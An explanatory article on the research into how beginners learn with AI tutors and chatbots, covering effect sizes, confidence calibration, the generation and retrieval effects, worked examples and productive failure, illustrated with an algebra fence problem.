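# Learning with AI tutors and the risk of confident misconceptions in beginners

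## How learning, understanding and confidence are measured

An AI tutor is a program built on a language model and set up to teach. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary mode, runs on the same kind of model but answers whatever a user asks. Beginners use both to get explanations, hints and worked solutions, and quite often just the answer, and the replies are usually clear and confident. Some beginners come away understanding the subject, while others come away with a false belief that they feel sure of and so have no reason to check. Researchers have run experiments on both outcomes, many of them long before chatbots, but the results are hard to interpret without a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

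Whether a model acts as a tutor or an assistant depends mostly on how it is set up. OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT in July 2025, so that one product offered both a general assistant and something closer to a tutor (Stone, *How does AI affect how we learn?*, 2025). In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) made a tutor out of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. They gave it the problem, the correct answer and a prepared explanation, and instructed it to lead the learner to the answer with questions instead of revealing it. When a student pastes the same problem into an ordinary chat window, the model has no instruction to withhold the answer and no answer key, so it has to work out the solution itself.

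A language model produces the text in the same way in both cases. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model uses the text so far to compute probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why the result can be fluent but unreliable. A model can learn spelling almost perfectly because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so even a model trained on error-free text would get some of them wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. A sentence with a wrong date is as well formed as one with the right date. They argue that further training often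 fails to fix this because most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. In May 2025 they asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

### The fence problem

One example is a school algebra problem from the experiment by Asher and colleagues. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides of length x and y. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate opening, which needs no fence. What equation links x and y?

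Without the gate, the fence would cover the whole perimeter, 2x + 2y. The gate takes up 10 feet, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y - 10 = 500. One participant instead wrote x + 2y = 500, believing that the gate removes a whole side. If x is 100 feet, y should be 155 feet, but the participant's equation gives 200. A yard of that size would need 590 feet of fence, 90 more than the daycare has.

The wrong equation, x + 2y = 500, is understandable because it would be correct if the yard lay along a river and one entire side needed no fence. The participant applied a rule that works for that kind of yard to a different kind.

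### What a novice lacks

A novice is a learner without the organised knowledge needed to solve or check problems in a subject. Novices struggle partly because of the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. Everyone has these limits, but someone who knows algebra reads the fence problem as a familiar perimeter with a bit missing. A beginner has to keep track of four sides, two letters, a total, a gate and the idea that an equation can express a limit on materials. According to cognitive load theory, which Asher and colleagues draw on, students struggle with problems that contain many elements they have not yet learned. Lacking organised knowledge also makes checking harder. An expert quickly notices that x + 2y leaves out a side, while a beginner has nothing to compare the expression with.

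Researchers define "novice" differently, so a finding about one study's novices may not apply to another's. Asher and colleagues admitted only adults who failed a basic problem of this type. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied students who used chatbots to debug machine-learning code. Their novices knew the key terms and had already trained simple models.

Beginners also make different kinds of errors. Someone who understands the gate but types 50 for 500 has made a slip, and will probably fix it on rereading. Someone who has no idea how to write a perimeter has a gap, and will leave the box empty or guess. A misconception is a false belief that the learner applies systematically, such as the belief that a gate removes a side. One wrong equation is rarely enough to tell these apart. Asking for the learner's reasoning helps. The participant in the experiment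 could write the full perimeter when asked, but then went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained that the gated side wasn't needed, which rules out a typing error and ignorance of perimeters. Setting another problem also helps, because a learner who holds the misconception should drop two sides when there are gates in two different sides.

### Performance and learning

Suppose this learner now correctly solves ten gate problems with an assistant open in the next window. That is performance, which is success during practice, perhaps with help. Learning is what the learner still knows and can do later without help.

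*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which learning occurred without better performance, or performance improved without learning. In a classic 1930 study, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food there kept making many errors. Another group found food only from day 11, and their errors promptly fell to about the level of rats that had found food from the start. These rats had been learning the maze before day 11, although their performance had not shown it.

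The opposite case, where short-term results overstate lasting learning, matters more for AI. Massed practice, or repeating the same thing in one sitting, usually improves short-term results, but people usually retain more when they spread practice over time. Some of the conditions that produce the most errors during practice also produce the most learning. Learners tend to judge what they will remember by their practice results, so they can end up preferring the worse method.

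Measuring learning therefore requires an unaided test, taken without AI. Soderstrom and Bjork count what people do immediately after practice as performance, so a test in the same hour is weaker evidence of learning than one a week later. A learner can also memorise 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 and reproduce it without understanding where the 10 came from. A transfer test, which asks for the same idea in a changed problem (with two gates, say, or a wider one), better shows whether the learner understood.

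In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue that research on generative AI tools often fails to separate the two. They cite an experiment in which undergraduates gave their classmates better feedback with AI assistance, but the advantage shrank once the assistance stopped.

### Comparing groups

A good score on an unaided test still needs to be compared with the scores of students who learned without AI. Students who choose to use an AI tutor may be keener or better prepared than those who don't, so researchers assign people to groups at random. With enough people, this makes the groups roughly alike in other respects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, in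 person and under supervision. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores both times, but by less the second time.

Even in a randomised experiment, the result depends on what the control group, the people who go without the AI, does instead. If one group gets feedback from a chatbot and the other gets no feedback, the benefit may come from the feedback and have little to do with AI. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, reviewed the experiments behind a prominent meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Deng and colleagues, which had put the benefit of ChatGPT at 0.70 SD, a unit explained below. Only 6 of 63 comparisons clearly matched the two groups on teaching method, practice and time. Many of the others reported too little to tell, and counting all of those as matched raises the number to 43.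 In 7 comparisons the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT during the final test, so those tests measured performance with help. A second meta-analysis had put the benefit at 0.87 SD for learning performance, but the journal retracted it in April 2026 over discrepancies that reduced confidence in its results.

Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, would interpret such an effect only if they had a precise description of what the AI group did, an equally clear one for the control group, and a valid test of learning. When they audited some of the same experiments, only a small minority met all three conditions.

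The unit in these figures, the standard deviation (SD), expresses how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers divide the difference between the groups by it:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean of AI group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{SD of the scores}}$$

If the scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points and the groups average 64 and 60, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

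Whether an effect of 0.2 SD is large depends on the comparison. By an old convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen it is small, but Cohen did not base the convention on studies of education. Kraft (2020) looked at almost 750 randomised trials of education programmes. The median effect was 0.10 SD and only about a tenth of effects reached 0.47 SD, according to the summary in the Center for Global Development's *We Need Interventions that Improve Student Learning*. Kraft therefore proposed calling effects of 0.20 SD or more large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects on standardised tests were below 0.05 SD. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) reports a mean effect of 0.06 SD across 141 large British and American trials, with confidence intervals that averaged 0.30 SD in width. A trial with exactly those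 figures would be compatible with anything from slight harm (-0.09 SD) to a large gain (0.21 SD).

An effect of 0.70 SD is surprisingly large next to these numbers, and the kind of study probably accounts for some of the difference. Measured effects are larger when the test closely matches what the programme taught, when students take it straight afterwards, and when the study is small. In Kraft's collection, trials with fewer than 100 students had effects eight times those of trials with more than 2,000. An effect of 0.2 SD on a general mathematics exam months later is therefore a much stronger result than 0.2 SD on a short quiz at the end of a session.

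### Confidence

From a test score alone, nobody can tell whether the learner knows which answers to trust. Researchers find out by asking for a confidence rating with each answer, for instance from 0% to 100%. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated learner gives 80% confidence to each of fifty answers, about forty of them will be correct. The simplest measure of a mismatch is

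$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{share correct}$$

The Brier score goes answer by answer. Write each confidence rating $c_i$ as a number between 0 and 1, let $o_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and average the squared differences over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means total certainty and a wrong answer every time. (There is another version that runs from 0 to 2. Bo and colleagues used it, so the average of 0.69 on their screening quiz is not as bad as it would be on the scale here.)

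Now imagine that Ana and Ben each answer five fence questions.

| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | right, 90% sure | right, 90% sure |
| Yard along a river | right, 90% sure | right, 90% sure |
| Yard with a dividing fence | right, 80% sure | right, 80% sure |
| One gate | wrong, 20% sure | wrong, 90% sure |
| Two gates | wrong, 20% sure | wrong, 90% sure |
| **Share correct** | 60% | 60% |
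| **Mean confidence** | 60% | 88% |
| **Overconfidence** | 0 | 28 points |
| **Brier score** | 0.028 | 0.336 |

A teacher who sees only the marks would treat Ana and Ben alike, even though Ana knows she guessed on the two gate questions and Ben was nearly certain of both his answers, which left out a whole side for every gate. Those two answers account for almost all of Ben's Brier score. Each adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, compared with 0.04 for each of Ana's.

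The overconfidence figure can mislead because it is an average. Suppose Ben had been only 40% sure of each of the three right answers. Mean confidence would drop to 60%, overconfidence would be zero, and by that measure Ben would look as well calibrated as Ana, even though the false belief about gates remained. The Brier score would rise to 0.54, but it is also a single number for the whole test, so finding the misconception requires looking at the separate answers.

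Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed pairing each multiple-choice answer with a rating of the student's certainty. A learner who is right and sure most likely knows the material. One who is right but unsure may have guessed, or may have knowledge that hasn't settled yet. A learner who is wrong and unsure usually has a gap in knowledge, and at least has a reason to ask someone. Being wrong and sure suggests a confident misconception, but one such answer doesn't prove it. People make slips with full confidence, and those who claim to be certain of something false often answer differently on another occasion. The evidence that Ben has a misconception is fairly strong because the same false rule turned up twice.

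Counting right answers also misses changes in how firmly someone holds a belief. Bo and colleagues had students rate statements on a slider from -100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after they used a chatbot. They then reversed the signs of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. A student who goes from -80 to -20 is still wrong, but may be much easier to persuade.

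A judgement of learning is a broader estimate of how well one has learned something as a whole. Asher and colleagues measured it by asking participants how strongly they agreed, on a six-point scale, that the instruction had prepared them well for questions on the topic. Researchers can compare these ratings with test scores to see whether the group that feels better prepared actually is, but they can't subtract a percentage of correct answers from a six-point rating to get an overconfidence score.

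## Producing an answer before seeing one

A beginner who asks a chatbot how to set up the fence equation can read the answer before writing anything down. Psychologists have long studied whether trying first matters, mostly with much simpler material than algebra. People usually remember something better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, a finding called the generation effect.

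The generation effect gets its name from Slamecka and Graf's *The Generation Effect* (1978). In their first experiment, 24 psychology students in Toronto went through 100 cards. Half the students read complete word pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid" and the letter f, knew the rule was to give a synonym, and had to come up with "fast" themselves. Everyone said both words aloud. The rule and the first letter meant that both groups nearly always ended up with the same words. This mattered because people who chose freely might pick words they would have remembered anyway.

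The students then picked out the words from sets of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right. Slamecka and Graf found the effect again when the same people did both tasks, when nobody expected a test, and when people had to recall the words with no options given. In the last experiment, which used rhymes, people recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

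These experiments involved very few wrong answers. The median error rate in the first was 6%, and the researchers left those items out of the scoring. They also reported confidence only for correct choices, so the results don't show whether generating an answer improves calibration.

Two meta-analyses pooled the experiments that followed. *The generation effect* (2007), by Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, covers 86 studies and puts the average benefit at 0.40 SD. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (2020), by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, covers 310 experiments, in which people remembered about 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. The 10-point gap shrank to 8 when the researchers allowed for the possibility that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. The gap was 16 points on tests more than a day later, though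 relatively few experiments waited that long.

The gap was 14 points when the same people generated some items and read others, but only 7 when one group generated items and another read them. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that the first design inflates the effect, partly because people may pay less attention to the items they only read. The 7-point figure is probably the better estimate of what a learner would gain by switching from reading answers to producing them.

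### Recalling what one has read

In those experiments people produced words they had known for years. Students more often need to remember something new, and they can use retrieval practice, which means putting the book away and trying to recall what it said. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages on topics such as sea otters. The students then either reread the passage or wrote down what they could remember, without any feedback. Five minutes later, the students who reread recalled 81% of the ideas, and those who had practised recall remembered 75%. A week later, the rereaders recalled 42% and the other group 56%.

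In a second experiment, some students read a passage in four study periods, while others read it in one and then recalled it three times. After a week, the first group remembered 40% of the passage and the second 61%. Yet the students who had only read were the most confident that they would remember it. A beginner who rereads a chatbot's explanation until it feels familiar could easily overestimate how much they will remember, too.

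Retrieval practice also works outside the laboratory. *Retrieval practice consistently benefits student learning*, a 2021 review by Agarwal, Nunes and Blunt, covers 50 experiments in schools and classrooms with 5,374 learners. Of the effects it reports, 57% were medium or large.

### Wrong guesses

Guessing wrongly before seeing the right answer can improve memory for it, although teachers might reasonably worry that beginners' frequent errors will stick. In some of the experiments in *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning* (Kornell, Hays and Bjork, 2009), people either studied a loosely related pair of words, such as "whale" and "mammal", or saw only "whale", guessed its partner, and then saw the right answer. The researchers excluded the few guesses that were right. People remembered the pairs better after guessing wrongly than after spending the whole time studying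 the correct pair.

Metcalfe (2017) reviewed this line of research in *Learning from Errors* and concluded that errors can help learning, including errors people feel sure of, provided corrective feedback follows. The guess also has to be related to the answer. In an experiment by Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), guessing helped with related word pairs but not with unrelated ones. Even after the test, participants tended to think guessing had been the worse method.

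Producing a wrong answer helps a learner much less if no correction follows. In *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) taught people foreign vocabulary and tested them again a week later. Showing the right answer after a wrong response raised later retention by 494%, while showing it after a right response made little difference.

The participant who wrote x + 2y = 500 for the fence problem left out a side. A learner who then sees the correct equation can compare the two and find the error, but without that correction the learner has only practised leaving out a side. Kornell and colleagues could guarantee that their corrections were right, whereas a chatbot's may be wrong. Productive failure, in which students attempt a whole problem they cannot yet solve before a teacher explains it, also depends on that explanation.

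### Why producing an answer might help

Researchers have proposed several causes. Producing an answer may make people think harder about what it means and how it relates to the question. Recalling something may strengthen the mental routes to it. And a failed attempt may show learners what they don't know, so they pay more attention to the answer when they see it.

Exposing gaps in students' knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Slamecka and Graf's students nearly always produced the right word, so they had few gaps to discover. Roediger and Karpicke's students may have noticed what they had forgotten, but they had no chance to go back and study it. With the unrelated word pairs, a failed guess exposes a gap just as clearly, but it doesn't help.

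The evidence for stronger retrieval routes is better. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) had people study words and later complete fragments of them. Some people filled in whatever word came to mind, while others used the fragment to recall a word they had studied. Deliberate recall produced better memory later, even though the fragments were the same, which suggests that retrieval practice does more than generation. Stronger routes less easily explain the benefit of a wrong guess, because the guesser hasn't retrieved the right answer. A guess might instead bring related ideas to mind, which then help the guesser remember the correction. That would explain why guessing doesn't help with unrelated pairs.

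Newer evidence suggests that deeper thinking increases the benefit of producing an answer. Finding a rhyme requires attention to sound more than meaning, so if depth matters, rhymes should produce a smaller gain. Slamecka and Graf saw no sign of this in 1978, but they had only a dozen or two people in each experiment. With far more data, McCurdy and colleagues found a gain of about 7 points for rhyming pairs and 12 for pairs related in meaning.

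Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. In experiments that varied the difficulty of the generation task, McCurdy and colleagues found gains of 18 points from easy tasks and 17 from hard ones. Rowland's meta-analysis of retrieval practice, *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), found that practice tests requiring recall helped more than those requiring only recognition. This suggests that effort matters, but recall also requires the learner to find the answer without seeing it. The benefit probably has several causes. Hirshman and Bjork concluded that no single cause could explain how the generation effect varied between tests with and without cues.

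### Limits for beginners and complex material

Most of these experiments used single words, which participants already knew. McCurdy and colleagues found essentially no benefit when people had to generate meaningless strings of letters. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found a benefit for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake", but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup". They concluded that the benefit depends on the parts of an item forming a unit for the learner. To someone who has just learned what a constraint is, an equation like 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 may be more like an unfamiliar compound than a familiar one. The evidence for arithmetic is mixed. Experiments with numbers show a larger average gain than those with words, but Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) point to experiments in which the advantage appeared only under certain conditions.

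When learners work with whole texts, the benefit depends on what they have to produce. Schindler and Richter (2023) pooled studies in which people reconstructed part of a text, for instance by filling in missing letters or putting jumbled sentences in order, and found an average benefit of 0.41 SD over reading. Putting sentences in order worked particularly well with explanatory texts, where the benefit was 0.77 SD. One theory is that textbook readers notice individual facts but often fail to connect them, and ordering the sentences makes them look for the connections. A story already has a familiar order, so filling in letters, which draws attention to details, helps more than ordering sentences.

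The theory fits the averages well, but Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, list several experiments in which unjumbling explanatory texts didn't help. They also note that the benefit for texts was smallest, at 0.33 SD, on tests a day to two weeks later, the opposite of the pattern for words. However, the difference between delays wasn't statistically significant.

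Researchers have argued most sharply about retrieval practice with complex material. In *Not New, but Nearly Forgotten*, van Gog and Sweller (2015) argued that its benefit shrinks or disappears as complexity rises. They defined complexity as the number of connected elements a learner has to consider together, as in the fence problem. Some of their evidence came from studies of problem solving. In one study, van Gog and Kester (2012) had 40 students either study worked examples or alternate between studying an example and solving a similar problem. The groups did equally well after five minutes, but a week later those who had only studied examples did better.

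Karpicke and Aue (2015) replied in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*. They objected that van Gog and Sweller had no measurable definition of complexity and had left out studies in which retrieval practice helped with complex texts. They argued that the failures came from the retrieval tasks, which asked for isolated words or came immediately after study. When they reanalysed the worked-example experiments together, they found a small positive effect. Rawson (2015) also thought the evidence didn't justify the negative conclusion.

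The replies are convincing about texts, where students can benefit from recalling a complicated passage if they understood it to begin with. The question is less settled for problem solving, partly because solving a new problem isn't quite the same as recalling an old one. A student who understands why the gate removes 10 feet can recall the idea and use it, but one who doesn't may have nothing useful to recall and probably needs another explanation before more practice.

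### Taking notes or asking a chatbot

None of this work involved AI. The closest test with AI is *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, published online in November 2025), which compares pupils who wrote notes on a text with pupils who asked a chatbot about it. Writing notes required some generation, because pupils had to choose what mattered and put it in their own words, but they had the text in front of them and didn't have to guess or recall anything.

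The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of nearly 400 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone studied one passage with only a chatbot. For the other, a randomly chosen group only took notes, while the rest took notes and used the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to help pupils understand the passage. Three days later, pupils took a surprise test without notes or AI.

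| Test after three days | Notes compared with chatbot alone | Notes and chatbot compared with chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage | 0.44 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Comprehension | 0.38 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Free recall | 0.21 SD | -0.02 SD |

On the factual questions, pupils averaged 10.8 points out of 20 after taking notes and 8.8 after using the chatbot. Combining notes with the chatbot produced much smaller gains, which were only just statistically significant, and didn't improve free recall.

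Copying may be one reason. About a quarter of the pupils who had both tools wrote notes in which more than 70% of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Those pupils did little of the note-making themselves. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that pupils could question the chatbot first and then take notes without it, or that the software could block pasting. They didn't test either idea.

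More pupils preferred the chatbot (42%) than preferred notes (27%), and the rest were undecided or indifferent. Pupils also rated the chatbot more helpful for understanding and learning the text, although they later remembered less. But when the choice was between the chatbot alone and the chatbot with notes, half preferred the combination and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason that 16% gave was that the chatbot did the work for them.

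Pupils asked the chatbot for explanations more often than summaries. Of their 4,929 prompts, 2,265 were requests for background or further explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela, 749 were for summaries, key points or timelines, and 615 were for help with the text itself, such as the meaning of "sanction". Only 39 were requests for a quiz or other help with memorising, and about 500 were off-topic. Pupils questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted in only six prompts. Some may have had doubts they didn't type, but there is little sign that pupils were checking what it told them.

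The questions about topics such as Mandela's imprisonment complicate the result. The test covered only the passage, so pupils who used the chatbot may have learned things that earned them no marks. The study also had no group that only read the text, so it doesn't show whether using the chatbot was worse than reading alone or just less helpful than taking notes. The pupils were more used to taking notes than to studying with a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model when they used it in 2024. A better model might explain the passage more clearly, but pupils could still let it summarise the passage for them.

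Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, varied how much AI help students received. Thirty students at the University of Michigan, who had all said they found note-taking difficult, watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes each. The software supplied structured notes every minute or two during one video, a short summary about every 15 seconds during another, and only a transcript during the third. Students could drag any of this text into their notes or type their own.

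On a test taken immediately afterwards without notes, students averaged 13.9 points after using the short summaries, about 11.9 after using the transcript and 10.3 after using the finished notes. When they revised their answers with their notes open, they still scored lowest with the finished notes, although they liked those best. The researchers had checked the AI's notes against the lectures, so errors in them don't explain the low scores. A better explanation may be that students did less with the finished notes. They edited only 8% of the points they took from them, compared with 40% of the summaries they used.

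The difference between the summaries and the finished notes is more than 1 SD, which is probably too large to expect elsewhere. The study was small, the test was immediate, and no group worked without AI. The transcript gave students the least help, but it didn't produce the best scores. Students found it hard to read while listening, and put some effort into deciphering it that could have gone into deciding what mattered in the lecture.

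## Worked examples and struggling first

Most of the evidence that producing an answer helps learning comes from studies of words and short texts, so it doesn't settle whether a beginner should attempt something like the fence problem before seeing a solution. Research on whole problems seems to conflict. Beginners often learn more by studying solutions than by solving problems, yet students who attempt a problem before a teacher explains the method often understand it better than students who hear the explanation first. Learners can use an AI assistant either way, since it will give them a full solution before they try the problem or after they fail.

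### Learning from solutions

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. The Learning Scientists, a group of cognitive psychologists, describe the typical experiment in *Worked Examples*. One group of students alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while another only solves problems. Both groups then take a test on the same mathematics, and the group that studied examples usually does better.

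Sweller and Cooper (1985) ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind, using algebra. They first showed that more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. In four further experiments, they tested whether worked examples could help students acquire this knowledge. Students got through the examples much faster than they could solve the same problems, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the last experiment, they needed about half the time and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. But the advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who has studied a worked example about a fence with one gate might therefore find the next gate problem easy and still get the problem about a yard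 along a river wrong.

In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 55 studies from primary school to university and found that worked examples improved maths performance by an average of 0.48 SD. The examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

The results varied widely, though. In an earlier version of the analysis, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) reported 185 effects ranging from -1.80 to 4.66 SD, and 41 of them were negative. The most extreme figures are probably partly due to small groups or closely matched tests.

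Correct examples worked better than examples containing mistakes. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) covers 42 papers that compared flawed examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average benefit of the flawed examples was only 0.14 SD.

### Why solving problems can get in the way

Sweller later developed cognitive load theory, which explains these results by the limits of working memory. Long-term memory is much less limited, and people who know a subject have stored its common types of problem there as schemas, such as "a perimeter with a bit missing". A schema is an organised piece of knowledge that takes up little room in working memory however much it contains.

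A beginner who lacks the schema has to search for a solution. They compare the given information with the goal, choose a step that might bring them closer, and try it while keeping the goal in mind. In the fence problem, a learner might try to write x in terms of y, wonder whether to multiply something by 10, and lose track of what the 500 was for. This search can fill working memory. Even a learner who reaches the right equation may have no attention left to notice why it is right, and so have nothing to reuse on the next problem.

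A worked example removes the search for a solution, which lowers extraneous load (the effort that comes from how a task is presented) and leaves more room for intrinsic load (the effort the material itself requires). The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that both kinds of load compete for the same working memory, so teachers should keep extraneous load as low as possible.

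The theory fits the algebra experiments well, but researchers can't observe load directly. They usually infer it from learners' ratings of their own effort or from how well they did, which makes it fairly easy to explain almost any result afterwards.

### Explaining the example to oneself

Learners may also waste the working memory that an example frees up. In *Self-explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), eight students thought aloud as they studied worked examples in a physics textbook. They had already passed tests on the background material and read a chapter on Newtonian mechanics, and no teacher gave them feedback.

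The students who later solved the most problems had explained the examples to themselves in much more detail. They worked out when each step would apply and what it achieved, and connected it with the principles in the chapter. They also judged their own understanding more accurately than the weaker students, who later relied heavily on the examples when solving problems. A clear solution is easy to follow, so a reader who never asks why a step is there can miss a gap in their own understanding.

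The study had only eight students and no random assignment, so it can't show that explaining caused the better results. Students who understand more may just have more to say. In the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, examples with prompts to self-explain had smaller effects than examples without them. That comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways, but it's a good reason not to assume that asking for an explanation always helps. Answering a prompt takes time and attention, and a confused learner may give a muddled explanation.

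### Reducing the help

*The expertise reversal effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments in which teaching methods that helped beginners stopped helping, or did harm, once learners knew more. Someone who already has a schema for perimeters doesn't need every step. Reading the steps anyway, and matching them against what they already know, takes up working memory for no benefit.

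A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and others pooled 60 studies of this reversal, with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about 0.51 SD, while those with a lot did better with less, by about 0.43 SD. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies were in primary schools.

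The Chartered College of Teaching points out that "expertise" here means skill at a narrow task. A learner could become an expert at one-gate fence problems in an afternoon, and the detailed explanations that helped at the start of a chat could hinder them by the end.

Teachers can deal with this by fading, which means removing steps from the solutions as the learner improves. A beginner might first study the whole solution to the fence problem. The next problem would have new measurements, and the learner would write the final equation. Another would supply only the full perimeter, and after that the learner would work alone. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) added prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind each worked step during fading. In their experiments, the prompts helped students with both similar and unfamiliar problems.

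### Struggling before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed productive failure, in which pupils try to solve a problem before they are taught the method. In one of his best-known tasks, pupils who have never heard of the standard deviation see how many goals several footballers scored each year and have to invent a way to measure who is most consistent. They might compare the highest and lowest years, or add up the changes from one year to the next, but they hardly ever arrive at the standard formula. A teacher then compares their ideas with one another and with the standard deviation, and explains what each idea misses.

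Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis pooled 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between students who tried problems before being taught and students who were taught first. Trying problems first improved conceptual understanding and transfer by 0.36 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. It made almost no difference (-0.03 SD) to procedural skills, such as carrying out a calculation correctly. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported that Kapur advised puzzling over a relevant problem before exploring the principles behind it.

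The benefit was larger in studies that closely followed Kapur's design, which includes group work, problems with several possible approaches, and a lesson that builds on the students' own solutions. But most of these were classroom studies, in which researchers assigned whole classes and the groups could differ in other ways, such as having different teachers. In the 81 comparisons with random assignment, where only the order changed, the average study met about a third of the design criteria. So the evidence for the full design is less well controlled than the evidence for trying first in general.

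Sinha and Kapur also gave a much higher estimate of the true effect, 0.87 SD, after correcting for publication bias, although such a correction should normally lower an average. Their method estimates the effect from the statistically significant results alone, which leaves out comparisons that found little or no benefit, and it can overestimate the average when effects vary. The 0.36 estimate is safer, but it may still be somewhat too high because they searched for studies among articles that cited papers on productive failure.

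### How both findings can be true

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued for teaching first in a 2006 paper, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. Their argument is based on cognitive load. Beginners who have to discover a method use their limited working memory to search for it, and they can search for a long time without learning anything. They may also practise mistakes. It's therefore better to explain the method fully, with examples, and to set problems once students have some knowledge.

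Defenders of inquiry-based teaching replied that good inquiry lessons do provide guidance through scaffolding, which is temporary support for steps that students can't yet take alone. Kapur agrees that beginners need explicit teaching, but he argues that it should come after they have tried the problem themselves. An attempt brings to mind what students already know and shows them where it falls short, so when the lesson comes, they know what problem the new method is supposed to solve. Searching for a solution does take effort, but students aren't expected to find the answer.

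Much of the conflict arises because the researchers compared different things. In the worked-example experiments, one group saw solutions and the other mostly solved problems without them. In the productive-failure experiments, both groups got the lesson, one before attempting the problems and the other after. The averages of 0.48 and 0.36 SD therefore measure different effects, and neither is evidence for leaving beginners to solve problems with no explanation. Kapur told Education Week (2024) that lessons which don't guide students through exploring and struggling fail to improve their results.

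Worked examples and trying first also help with partly different things. Sweller and Cooper's students improved on problems just like those they had studied, whereas trying first helps with understanding and transfer. For example, Sinha told Tech & Learning that students who only have to compute a standard deviation do as well with instruction first, but those who need to understand the steps or apply them in a new context do better if they try a problem beforehand.

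Students in productive-failure studies are beginners, at least with the concept they are about to learn, so we can't simply say that beginners need examples and more advanced students should struggle. But these students do know something relevant. Any football fan, for example, has some idea of what a consistent player is. Someone who can't make a meaningful attempt has little to compare with the lesson later. This may be why pupils in the second to fifth grades got no benefit from trying first (-0.09 SD), although Sinha and Kapur also suggest that younger children are worse at planning and checking their attempts.

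Sinha and Kapur acknowledge that the advantage of trying first may also shrink as material becomes more complex, citing Ashman and colleagues (2020). Three-quarters of Sinha and Kapur's comparisons came from mathematics and physics, often from the same few topics, so we can't be very confident about how complex material can be before the advantage fades.

The participant who wrote x + 2y = 500 for the fence problem is probably a good candidate for trying a problem before seeing an example. That person could already write a full perimeter and had a specific wrong idea about gates that an explanation could address. Someone who doesn't know what a perimeter is would probably do better starting with an example.

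### The assistance dilemma

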